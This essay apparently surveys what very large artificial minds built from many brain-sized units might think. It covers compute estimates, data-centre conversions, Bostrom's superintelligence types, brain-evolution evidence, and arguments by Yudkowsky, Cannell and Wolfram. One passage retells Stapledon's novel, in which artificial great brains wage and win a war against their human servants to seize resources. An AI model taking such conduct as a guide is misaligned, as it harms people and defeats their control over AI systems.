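# Very large artificial minds built from many brain-sized units, and how they would think

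## What a brain-sized unit is and what could be built from many of them

Very large artificial minds are hypothetical thinking machines with far more hardware than a human brain. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have imagined them in many forms, including a single system that fills a room, a cluster of processors each as powerful as a brain, and a computer the size of a planet. They all ask what kind of mind would result from the hardware of thousands or millions of brains. Some expect it to think much as people do, but faster or as many minds at once, while others expect it to have thoughts no person could have.

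The question grew out of the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good put forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon be far behind.

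Good imagined a machine closer in size to one brain than to a million. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural net, with an ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system attached. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought, simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another). A computer that did one thing at a time might pulse a million times faster than the brain and, on those figures, still be millions of times too slow. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units running at once, and he suggested using tiny short-range radio transmitters instead of wiring. But he allowed that a machine with reliable parts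 might manage with far fewer operations, because neurons are unreliable and the brain devotes part of its activity to redundancy.

Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He offered no derivation, and a doubling is very small compared with the increases imagined in later thought experiments. A few pages later in the paper, he gave what looks like a counterexample. According to a source he cited, whales have about three times as many neurons as people. "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" he wrote. If they are not, tripling the neurons is not enough by itself, and the way the extra hardware is organised must matter too.

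### The brain as a unit of measure

A brain-sized unit is a piece of hardware with roughly the computing capacity of one human brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. It takes up about 1.3 litres, though healthy brains differ in size by up to a factor of two, and it runs on about 20 watts. Its computing rate is much harder to estimate than these quantities, because neurons do not perform arithmetic in any obvious sense.

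The most thorough attempt to estimate this computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith looked for a number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, additions and multiplications on decimal-like numbers) that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform. He gave most weight to a method based on the brain's mechanisms, which counts the spikes (brief electrical pulses that neurons send) arriving at synapses each second and assigns some number of operations to each arrival. In the physicist Max Tegmark's version, 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections and firing once per second, produce 10¹⁵ events per second, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at one operation per event. The inventor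 Ray Kurzweil started from 10¹⁶ events per second and allowed a thousand calculations for each, to cover the complicated behaviour of a neuron's branches, which gave 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes about 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Physics also sets an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts could perform no more than about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second.

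Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. An amount that is enough may still be more than the minimum. He compared the problem to that of a builder who wants to know how many bricks a bridge needs and has only a steel bridge to study. The builder may learn that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning whether half as many would. The estimate also doesn't cover software. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

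The middle of the range has not changed since 2020, despite further argument, much of it informal and online. Some people prefer 10¹⁴, arguing that the average synapse carries only about one spike per second. Others, using different sources, get slightly more than 10¹⁵. Some also object that counting spikes covers only what a brain does over a few seconds and omits slower processes, such as the changes in synapses through which it learns. The conversions below use 10¹⁵ as the rate of one unit, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in either direction.

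### A room and a data centre in brain-sized units

A room five metres long, four metres wide and two and a half metres high has a volume of 50 cubic metres, enough to hold about 38,000 brains of 1.3 litres each. Together they would contain some 3 × 10¹⁵ neurons, draw about 770 kilowatts at 20 watts each, and perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. This estimate for a mind the size of a room leaves no space for cooling or for cables between the brains, which would give off as much heat as nearly four hundred domestic heaters.

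Real machines are already larger than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists New Carlisle in Indiana as the largest site in November 2026 in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon owns the site's chips, and the AI company Anthropic uses them. The computing hardware there can draw about 1,037 megawatts, enough for 52 million brains at 20 watts each.

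Converting by computing rate gives about one thirty-second as many brain-sized units as converting by power. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the site has the computing capacity of about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, that makes 1.6 million units.

The gap is a difference in efficiency. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, the chips at New Carlisle need about 640 watts to do the same. But that "if" carries all the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate, and the count of units moves with it:

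| Assumed rate of one brain (operations per second) | Brain-sized units at New Carlisle | Power per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 160 million | 6 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.6 million | 640 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 16,000 | 64 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | 1.6 | 640 megawatts |

The two conversions would agree if a brain's rate were about 3 × 10¹³, which is within the range Carlsmith found plausible. If the rate were lower, the chips would be more efficient than the brain. Carlsmith thought a brain was unlikely to need more than 10²¹, and at that rate the largest AI site in the world would match one or two human brains.

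Errors in the data-centre figures are small by comparison. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The site with the most power may not necessarily have the most computing capacity, since some chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a rival site, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents during 2026, or about 2.2 million brain-sized units. All of these rates are theoretical peaks for low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, and working programs run below them.

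The count of 1.6 million brain-sized units is based only on computing rate, and counting by memory would give yet another answer. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much space, so his program recomputed the simulated anatomy at every step. Giving 1.6 million units that much storage each would take 16 billion terabytes.

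The price of one brain-sized unit has fallen far below Good's figure of $100 billion. New Carlisle cost an estimated $39.3 billion, or about $24,000 for each unit of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### Four ways to spend the hardware

The total number of brain-sized units does not tell us how they are organised into minds. Epoch AI points out that a data centre may not work as a single cluster even if all its servers are on one network, because its owner can divide it among many unrelated jobs. The same hardware can be used for more, larger, faster or better-designed minds, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of machine intelligence, has argued that these are far from equally good uses of it.

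The room of 38,000 units could run as many minds as a town has people, each about as able as one person. It could instead run a single brain with 38,000 times the usual number of neurons. If all the capacity went into speed, one human-like mind would live through a year in about fourteen minutes, provided its work could be divided that finely without the parts waiting on one another. Better design is the hardest option to picture because nobody can yet say what the improved arrangement would be, and it might not need all the units.

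The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the results differently in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster than a person at what people already do. Adding more minds leads to the collective form, and making minds faster leads to the speed form. Building larger or better-designed minds is an attempt at the quality form, though a larger brain might only be slower.

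*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, compares a faster mind with a group of minds using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had a clever way to divide the search. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well, since it can take the members' parts in turn and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. A group, however, often has more varied knowledge and approaches than one person. According to the guide, a fast mind could adopt different approaches at different times, which seems right for knowledge it can look up but less obviously right for habits of thought it does not know it has.

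Bostrom also distinguished between what a form of superintelligence can do directly and indirectly. Each form is better than the others at some tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so all of them can do the same things indirectly. That holds only if the starting form, such as a group of a million minds, is good enough at research to design its successor.

### The cognitive profile

Such different machines are easier to compare by their cognitive profiles, the patterns of their strengths and weaknesses, than by the single word "intelligence". Working memory is how much a mind can hold at once, and breadth of knowledge is how much it can draw on in total. Abstraction is the ability to treat many particular cases as instances of one idea. Speed is the rate at which a mind takes single steps of thought. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A thousand-line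 deduction in which each line depends on the one before has a serial depth of a thousand, and extra helpers do not shorten it.

Two further parts of the profile rarely come up for humans but are important for a machine that fills a building. One is how many lines of thought the mind runs at once. The other is internal delay, the time one part of the mind must wait for information from another. This delay depends on latency (how long a signal takes to arrive) and bandwidth (how much information the connection can carry per second). According to Bostrom's figures, as given in *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A large machine could lose part of that advantage because signals take longer to cross it.

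Good had already noticed that a machine's abilities can be uneven compared with a person's. He reckoned that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a computer of the early 1960s could store that many without much difficulty. He thought the "near magic" of human memory was in recall, the ability to get from a vague clue to the right fact. A machine of that period could have stored as much as a person and still been hopeless at retrieving it.

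### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

Writers who say that a vast mind would have qualitatively new thoughts may mean any of three things, which call for different evidence.

A thought is new in principle if no human could reach it or follow it, even with unlimited time, paper and help. The usual analogy is that no amount of teaching will get a cat to understand prime numbers, and some ideas may be just as far beyond people. Nobody can give an example, because people would already partly grasp any idea they could recognise as one. One reason to doubt that such ideas exist is that a person with enough time and paper can work through any computer program by hand, and so can reach any result the machine can compute. But that person may carry out every instruction correctly without understanding what the calculation was about. The disagreement is over whether "following" a thought means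 performing the steps or understanding them.

A thought is new in practice if a human could follow each of its steps but no human could find it or hold it in mind as a whole. For example, in 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers, and the proof came to about 200 terabytes. A patient student could check any line of it, but it is too long for anyone to read in full.

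An ability is sudden with size if minds below some size lack it and minds above that size have it. Suppose that solving a puzzle requires keeping five facts in view at once. A mind with room for only four will always fail unaided, while a mind with room for five can succeed. The larger mind differs only in having room for one more fact, and the smaller one could make up the difference by writing a fact down. An ability can therefore appear suddenly without being new in principle, and a sudden jump is not evidence that people could never follow the result.

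### Whether one mind can be "smarter" than another

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He objects that people who work in technology tend to picture intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end. He names Bostrom's book as an example. This picture makes it easy to extend the line past the genius and declare that a superhuman mind lies further along.

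We can accept Kelly's premise and still avoid much of his conclusion by comparing minds by their profiles. If one mind equals or exceeds another on every component, and exceeds it on at least one, it is more capable, and we need no common scale to say so. Good's definition already has this form, since his machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, however they are weighted. Kelly is right when each mind is ahead on some components. A data centre that runs a million lines of thought, but whose parts are slow to exchange information, is better at some tasks and worse at others than a quick person with one line of thought. Neither is smarter overall, and any ranking depends on which tasks somebody cares about. The choice of components also matters, because a different list could reverse a close comparison.

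*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. The profile does not address several of his other claims: that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite, that cost will constrain the imitation of human thought in other materials, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. The falling price of a brain-sized unit weakens the claim about cost where hardware is concerned. Whether the dimensions have limits, and whether a mind with enormous resources would reach them, depends on how each component changes as the hardware grows.

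## From chimpanzee to human: what a larger brain changed

A human brain weighs about 1,460 grams and a chimpanzee's about 450, according to Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. The human brain is a little over three times as heavy, though some writers round this up to four. Humans also have language, mathematics and science, which chimpanzees lack. No other known increase in brain size came with such changes, so this comparison is the closest thing to a test of how size affects a mind. But it is a single case, and human ancestors changed in several other ways while their brains were growing.

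If a larger brain was enough by itself to produce algebra, one brain with the hardware of many people might have ideas as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee. If algebra came mostly from language or better-organised circuits, adding hardware to a human-like mind might only produce more thinking of the kind humans already do.

### Neurons in apes, elephants and whales

Weight is a poor measure of how many neurons a brain has, because neurons take up far more room in some animals than in others. In most groups of mammals, species with more neurons also have larger neurons that are spaced further apart, but this is much less true of primates. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues report that brain mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.29 in non-primates and 1.13 in primates. A brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 19.5 times as heavy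 in non-primates and about 13.5 times as heavy in primates.

These researchers count neurons by grinding brain tissue in detergent into an even suspension of cell nuclei, then counting the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. They distinguish neurons from other cells with an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons. The counts below are for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that researchers associate with higher cognition.

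| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2012) argued in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* that the human brain looks like a bigger version of other primate brains. It has 86 billion neurons, while *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. The human brain does not fit the primate pattern exactly. The formula that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues use for primates predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons in a person based on the weight of the whole brain, which is 50% more than the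 real count, but a prediction based on the weight of the cortex alone is about right.

The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, which is what Good believed of whales. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in one adult male, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps to control movement. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number, although it weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant had 45. The extra ones may help to control the trunk, or to communicate with very low-pitched sounds. An animal can therefore have three times as many neurons as a person and still not do mathematics, if nearly all of them are in the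 cerebellum.

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. That is more than in any other mammal studied until then, including people. If they are right, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough either.

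Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think Mortensen's figure for pilot whales is about twelve times too high, and predict about 3 billion cortical neurons instead. They found 3.2 billion in a minke whale, where an earlier team using a method similar to Mortensen's had estimated 12.8 billion. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, since the earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices of minke whale cortex and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

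That criticism is persuasive, but the researchers behind the new count had no pilot whale to examine. They counted the neurons in half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result. One of them, Herculano-Houzel, also has a stake in the answer. She has long argued that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of a species' cognitive ability, and a dolphin with 37 billion would be a serious problem for that idea. Neurons also differ between species, so equal counts don't imply equal hardware. The minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and fewer branches than a giraffe's, and they may use much of their energy to produce heat.

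Cortical neuron counts also differ among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had about twice as many neurons as others. Part of that spread is probably error. But a twofold gap is about as large as the gap between people and gorillas, and the people with the fewest neurons presumably learned to talk and count like everyone else.

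### Better circuits and bigger brains

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the differences between people and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lie in how the brain processes information. He argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. If quadrupling the size of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years.

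The slow growth of brains in human evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that something besides size mattered, because other things limit brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that limited energy stops other apes from having more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit. If so, brains would have grown slowly even if size was all that mattered.

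According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers and proportions of cell types as that of other great apes, but about 8 billion more neurons. It also seems to have more modules of a familiar kind, and more numerous and varied areas. Some researchers see signs of reorganisation in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This region makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*. *A Brain for Speech* treats the reorganisation as contentious and favours the view that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher areas. Counts of cells and areas reveal little about the computations that circuits perform, so they could miss an important change in the brain's algorithms.

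Yudkowsky next argues that brain size must have mattered too. He reasons that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about the same number of surviving offspring whether the body uses it for the brain or the immune system. Otherwise, natural selection would shift energy toward the use that added more.

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra neurons added little to thinking, or extra thinking added little to survival, the species would keep the energy saving and its brain would shrink. The brains of human ancestors grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms had made each additional neuron more useful, and that better thinking still improved survival.

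Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. Someone who buys efficient bulbs will spend less on light if their rooms are already bright enough, but their total bill can go up if cheaper light makes it worth lighting the garden and the garage too. In this account, human ancestors put more energy into thinking because thinking had come to bring more benefit for the energy it used.

Better algorithms would not always have this effect. Yudkowsky imagines meals made of one hot dog and one bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, if one essential part of a brain scaled badly, making the other parts more efficient would not allow much more thought.

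The argument shows that returns on size were positive, but not how large they were. Yudkowsky says that because algorithms and size changed together, we can learn very little from the fourfold growth about what the same growth would do with unchanged algorithms. He does not consider in this argument that richer food could have let human ancestors support bigger brains without any improvement in the algorithms.

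He has a stronger case for rejecting the idea that equal steps in ability always require multiplying the hardware. Whatever the mix of causes, modern people evolved from *Australopithecus* without a hundredfold increase in brain size.

Brain size seems to have stopped growing more recently. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. The birth canal could explain why nobody has a head three times the usual size, but many people with larger heads than average were born safely, so the limit is probably not a hard one. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. Extra neurons may have stopped adding much ability, or extra ability may no longer have led people to have many more children. John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky usually cites as an example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

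### Brain size and test scores

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at around 0.3, which means brain size predicts about 9% of the variation in scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 4.5 points above average. The effect of size itself may be smaller, because good childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could improve both brain growth and test scores.

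Yudkowsky adds that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size to be far more productive than the average person of his time. Some living people have brains 25% larger than average, so a brain that size is not automatically superintelligent.

Comparisons between people come closer than the others to isolating the effect of brain size, because the people belong to one species and often share a language and a culture. They suggest that size has a small effect. But they cover a narrow range of sizes, and a small effect within that range is compatible with a large change at three times the size.

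### Adding identical bricks

Size might also have an effect that appears suddenly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. If k is 0.9, one neutron leads to a total of ten before the chain dies out, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.99, the total is a hundred, and once k passes 1, the chain keeps growing.

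Each added layer of bricks raises k slightly, because a neutron meets more atoms on its way out. Fermi calculated that his pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers, although the bricks in the 57th were no different from the others. When his team let the reaction run, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

For a mind that can improve itself, k is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. More hardware could raise k because each better algorithm would have more hardware to run on. Yudkowsky compares this to a company that can pay $1 million to make all its processes 1% better, which is a terrible purchase if the company is worth $10 million but an excellent one if it is worth $1 billion. Similarly, an AI design that could improve itself only a little might improve rapidly if it ran on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.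 He thinks a milder version of this loop could have operated in human evolution, with larger brains making better algorithms more valuable and vice versa.

Yudkowsky says he does not mean the pile as an argument by analogy, and it would be a poor one. Fermi could find the critical layer because he understood neutrons, but nobody has a comparable theory of thinking. Yudkowsky sees very little way to put a probability on such a jump, and he describes size as "a kind of cognitive investment about which I think I know relatively little". He also considers it pointless to predict when AI will arrive from computing power alone, because the return on hardware changes whenever the algorithms do. The threshold in this comparison is in the rate of improvement, so a machine could cross it while people could still follow all of its thoughts.

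### Language and one-time gains

People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are also many more people than chimpanzees, and people are much better at telling one another things. Yudkowsky points out that the more of the achievement we credit to the size of the population and to writing, the less we can credit to the power of a single brain.

He considers the objection that the decisive step from chimpanzee to human was perhaps becoming able to pass on knowledge so that it builds up over generations. If so, a still larger brain would not bring a second gain of the same kind, because a species can cross that threshold only once. One reply is that people may have barely crossed it. They can talk, but they cannot copy a skill from one head to another or make thousands of duplicates of Einstein, as artificial minds might.

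The objector can answer that going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what each person learns might multiply a population's achievements more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand minds that shared everything perfectly could then achieve less than a hundred million that shared 1%. Yudkowsky notes that the printing press is hard to reconcile with this model, because it only improved on existing ways of sharing knowledge, yet seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech.

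He readily accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds. He finds it harder to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way past them, and harder still that no more thresholds lie ahead. He is least persuaded that people have crossed a final threshold of generality.

Others give language and culture most of the credit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to the knowledge and skills that cultures accumulate. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, takes a similar position in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), where he describes the human brain as a standard primate brain, "scaled up a bit" and trained for longer. In his view, the great change came when language connected those brains into families, tribes and civilisations. Most of what an animal has learned is lost when it dies,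 while a person can start from what earlier generations worked out. Cannell thinks that people without culture would not be much smarter than apes, and that artificial minds cannot repeat the leap because it happens only once.

Cannell does think size can help. A small neural network can learn to predict everything important about the board game Go, so a brain-sized network would be wasted on it. But the real world is so much more complicated that he sees no size beyond which a larger network would stop predicting it better, provided it has enough data and computing power to learn from.

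The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pressed him on this point in an online discussion. Byrnes argued that one human would easily outdo a large group of chimpanzees at science, even if the chimpanzees worked together and thought at enormous speed. So it is at least plausible that one mind like a human brain scaled up threefold would outdo many ordinary human minds working together at enormous speed.

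Cannell replied with a rough estimate that the human brain gets perhaps ten times the effective training of a chimpanzee's, allowing for its size, its longer childhood and some changes in its structure. He agreed that scale by itself brings new capabilities, but said the main one was language, which changed what brains could learn from. A chimpanzee learns from about 10⁸ seconds of its own experience, he said, and a person from about 10⁹ seconds that contain a compressed version of what everyone before them learned. (The first figure is only about three years, which seems low for an ape, but the argument does not depend on it.) The amount of experience behind each person's education therefore grows with the human population, even if lifespans stay the same.

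Byrnes asked why, if one increase in scale had made language possible, another shouldn't make something else possible. Cannell answered that a larger mind would gain new skills and a kind of wisdom, but nothing that changed the rules of learning as language had. He did not rule out another change of that size, but said that making brains bigger would not automatically bring one. He expected speed to be the most important advantage of digital minds.

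Byrnes and Cannell agree that scale helped make language possible, but they disagree about whether more scale could produce another comparable ability. The chimpanzees in Byrnes's example do badly partly because they cannot explain their discoveries to one another. A group of human-like minds could, which weakens the comparison. Byrnes could reply that human speech may look just as limited to a larger mind with a better way to share its thoughts. He has no example of such an ability, though Cannell has no evidence against it either.

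### Causes that grew together

Size, better algorithms and culture probably strengthened one another. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes the growth of the human brain as a set of mutually reinforcing cycles, some within individuals and some across generations. Once people could talk, a brain that learned faster had more to learn, which made a larger brain more valuable. If so, the share of the change due to size may have no single value, just as we cannot divide the area of a rectangle between its length and its width.

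We cannot tell from human evolution whether any human ability appeared suddenly as brains grew. No surviving species has a brain like ours without language, or full human language with a chimpanzee-sized brain. Researchers can measure the skulls of the human ancestors in between, but they have no test results for them. Language could have appeared quite suddenly once brains reached a certain size, or developed gradually over a million years.

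The comparison with chimpanzees gives stronger support to the idea that some thoughts are out of reach for some minds. A speaker in Yudkowsky's debate suggests that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even with a million years and the ability to transfer skills directly from brain to brain. If so, linear algebra is beyond chimpanzees in the same way that a thought that is new in principle would be beyond people. But the chimpanzee's difficulty could come from the size of its brain, its circuits or both.

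A clean test would be to enlarge a chimpanzee's brain without changing its circuits, then raise the animal among people. Nobody can do that, but engineers can do something similar with artificial neural networks by enlarging them while keeping the basic design and training data the same.

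## A single brain with a thousand times as many neurons

In *Last and First Men* (1930), a fictional history of the next two billion years, the British writer Olaf Stapledon imagined brains the size of buildings. A later human species works for several thousand years to breed a "super-brain" and grows one twelve feet across from a human egg, by stunting the body and lower brain and stimulating the cerebral hemispheres, the large folded upper part. A sphere that wide would have the volume of nearly 20,000 human brains. An electric pump serves as its heart and a chemical factory as its gut. The creature starts to go mad in its second year and dies after four, partly because its brain is too heavy.

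Four centuries later, the breeders spread the cells of a growing brain through pigeonholes in a concrete turret forty feet in diameter. This brain takes eight years to reach the level of a newborn baby and almost fifty to reach that of a bright adolescent. Within another ten years, it learns everything the breeders can teach it and concludes that much of it is wrong.

The main strength of Stapledon's great brain is breadth. It reconstructs the history of life on Earth and discovers relativity and quantum theory, which physicists already knew about when Stapledon was writing in 1930. It also solves the problem of good and evil, though he doesn't say how. It sets up colleges of specialists who each understand some of their own subject, but only the great brain sees how all the subjects fit together. It is endlessly curious, but it has no fear, anger, sexual desire or affection. It governs people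 as a skilled trainer handles animals, predicting their behaviour without sharing their feelings.

The great brain eventually has some ten thousand others built, all linked by radio. They make steady progress for about three thousand years and then run out of new lines of research. They plan to multiply their numbers a thousandfold, and they fight and win a war with their human servants over the resources this would take, but are no closer to the answers they want. Stapledon has them conclude that "something more than mere bulk of brain was needed". They blame their lack of bodies and lower brain tissue, which has left them unable to see why people value art or one another. So they design a successor species. Stapledon writes that its aims are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of apes.

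Stapledon invented all of this and gives no argument that a mind needs a body to appreciate love or art. The long childhood is more plausible, because a larger brain has more to learn before it can make full use of its size.

### Shortcuts through a complicated world

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the programming language Wolfram Language, considers larger brains in his essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He asks what a brain could do if it had 100 trillion neurons, rather than the human brain's 100 billion or so, but kept the same basic design.

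His answer depends on an idea he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. One example uses a row of black and white squares and a rule that produces the next row by recolouring each square according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Some rules soon produce a repeating pattern, so the first few rows are enough to predict the millionth. With other rules, the only known way to find the millionth row is to work out every row before it.

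Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process has some regular features that allow shortcuts, which he calls pockets of reducibility. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a tyre, for example, but the pressure rises with the temperature in a simple way. Wolfram thinks brains work by exploiting such shortcuts. A human brain takes in signals from a few million sensory cells and decides what to do next a few times a second, which leaves no time to simulate the world in detail. Concepts are shortcuts of this kind. The word "rock" lets us ignore almost everything about a particular rock and still know that kicking it will hurt.

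Wolfram reasons that a larger brain could hold more of these shortcuts in mind. He says it is a fact about computation that there are infinitely many, so no brain would ever run out, but he doesn't prove this in the essay. Even if he is right, the next thousand shortcuts might be less useful than the ones people already have. He accepts that some new knowledge may be too obscure to affect any practical decision, but he expects the world to keep producing surprises that make obscure knowledge matter.

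### What 100 trillion neurons might do

Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram wonders whether that number reflects the size of our brains. If vocabulary grew in proportion to neurons, the larger brain would use 30 million. He notes that artificial neural networks can already have millions of clusters of activity that look like concepts, most of which have no name in any human language, but he leaves open whether these would be useful outside the network that formed them. Vocabulary also depends on what people need to communicate. It is reasonable to infer that a larger brain could distinguish more concepts, but any particular number is a guess.

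With more words, grammar could become shallower, because fewer phrases would need to be nested inside others. A sailor, for example, says "halyard" instead of "the rope that pulls up the sail". Wolfram expects a language full of such words to be faster but more rigid, because speakers often adjust their meaning by changing one word in a phrase. It would also take longer to learn. He has good grounds for these expectations, since technical jargon already has all three effects.

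Such a brain could take far longer to educate. According to Wolfram, an artificial network can remember a few times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as it has connections, and the computation needed to train it is roughly the number of connections multiplied by the number of tokens. A network with a thousand times the connections could therefore remember a thousand times as much text, but training it would take a million times the computation. Even if the larger brain performed a thousand times as many operations per second, filling its memory would take a thousand times as long. Twenty years of education would become 20,000, compared with fifty in Stapledon's novel. A brain might learn more efficiently than this, or use its extra capacity without filling it.

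Working memory should grow too. Wolfram says adults can hold perhaps five or seven items in mind at once, and young children and other animals fewer. More working memory would allow more deeply nested sentences. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most readers lose track of who did what. A larger brain might follow it easily, although with so many more words it would need less nesting. The comparison with children and animals supports an increase, but it can't be used to tell whether a brain with a thousand times as many neurons would hold ten items or several thousand.

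Wolfram bases his case for deeper abstraction largely on his own experience. "Double it" is an operation on a number. "Do it ten times" is an operation on an operation, since "it" could be doubling or anything else, and further operations can act on that one. Users of his programming language, including Wolfram himself, often need months or years to get used to one level before they can move to the next. He thinks a brain with more capacity could reach higher levels, and perhaps reach them faster if it could remember more examples.

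But Wolfram also reports that most high-level abstractions don't feel different in kind once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning apply to new objects. He makes an exception for a few shocks, such as his discovery that very simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. This is one person's testimony about abstractions that a human managed to reach, so it can't rule out stranger ones at higher levels. If the pattern continues, though, the extra levels would mostly involve familiar kinds of reasoning about new objects. He suspects that education partly explains why some minds reach a given level and others don't, and that capacity explains the rest.

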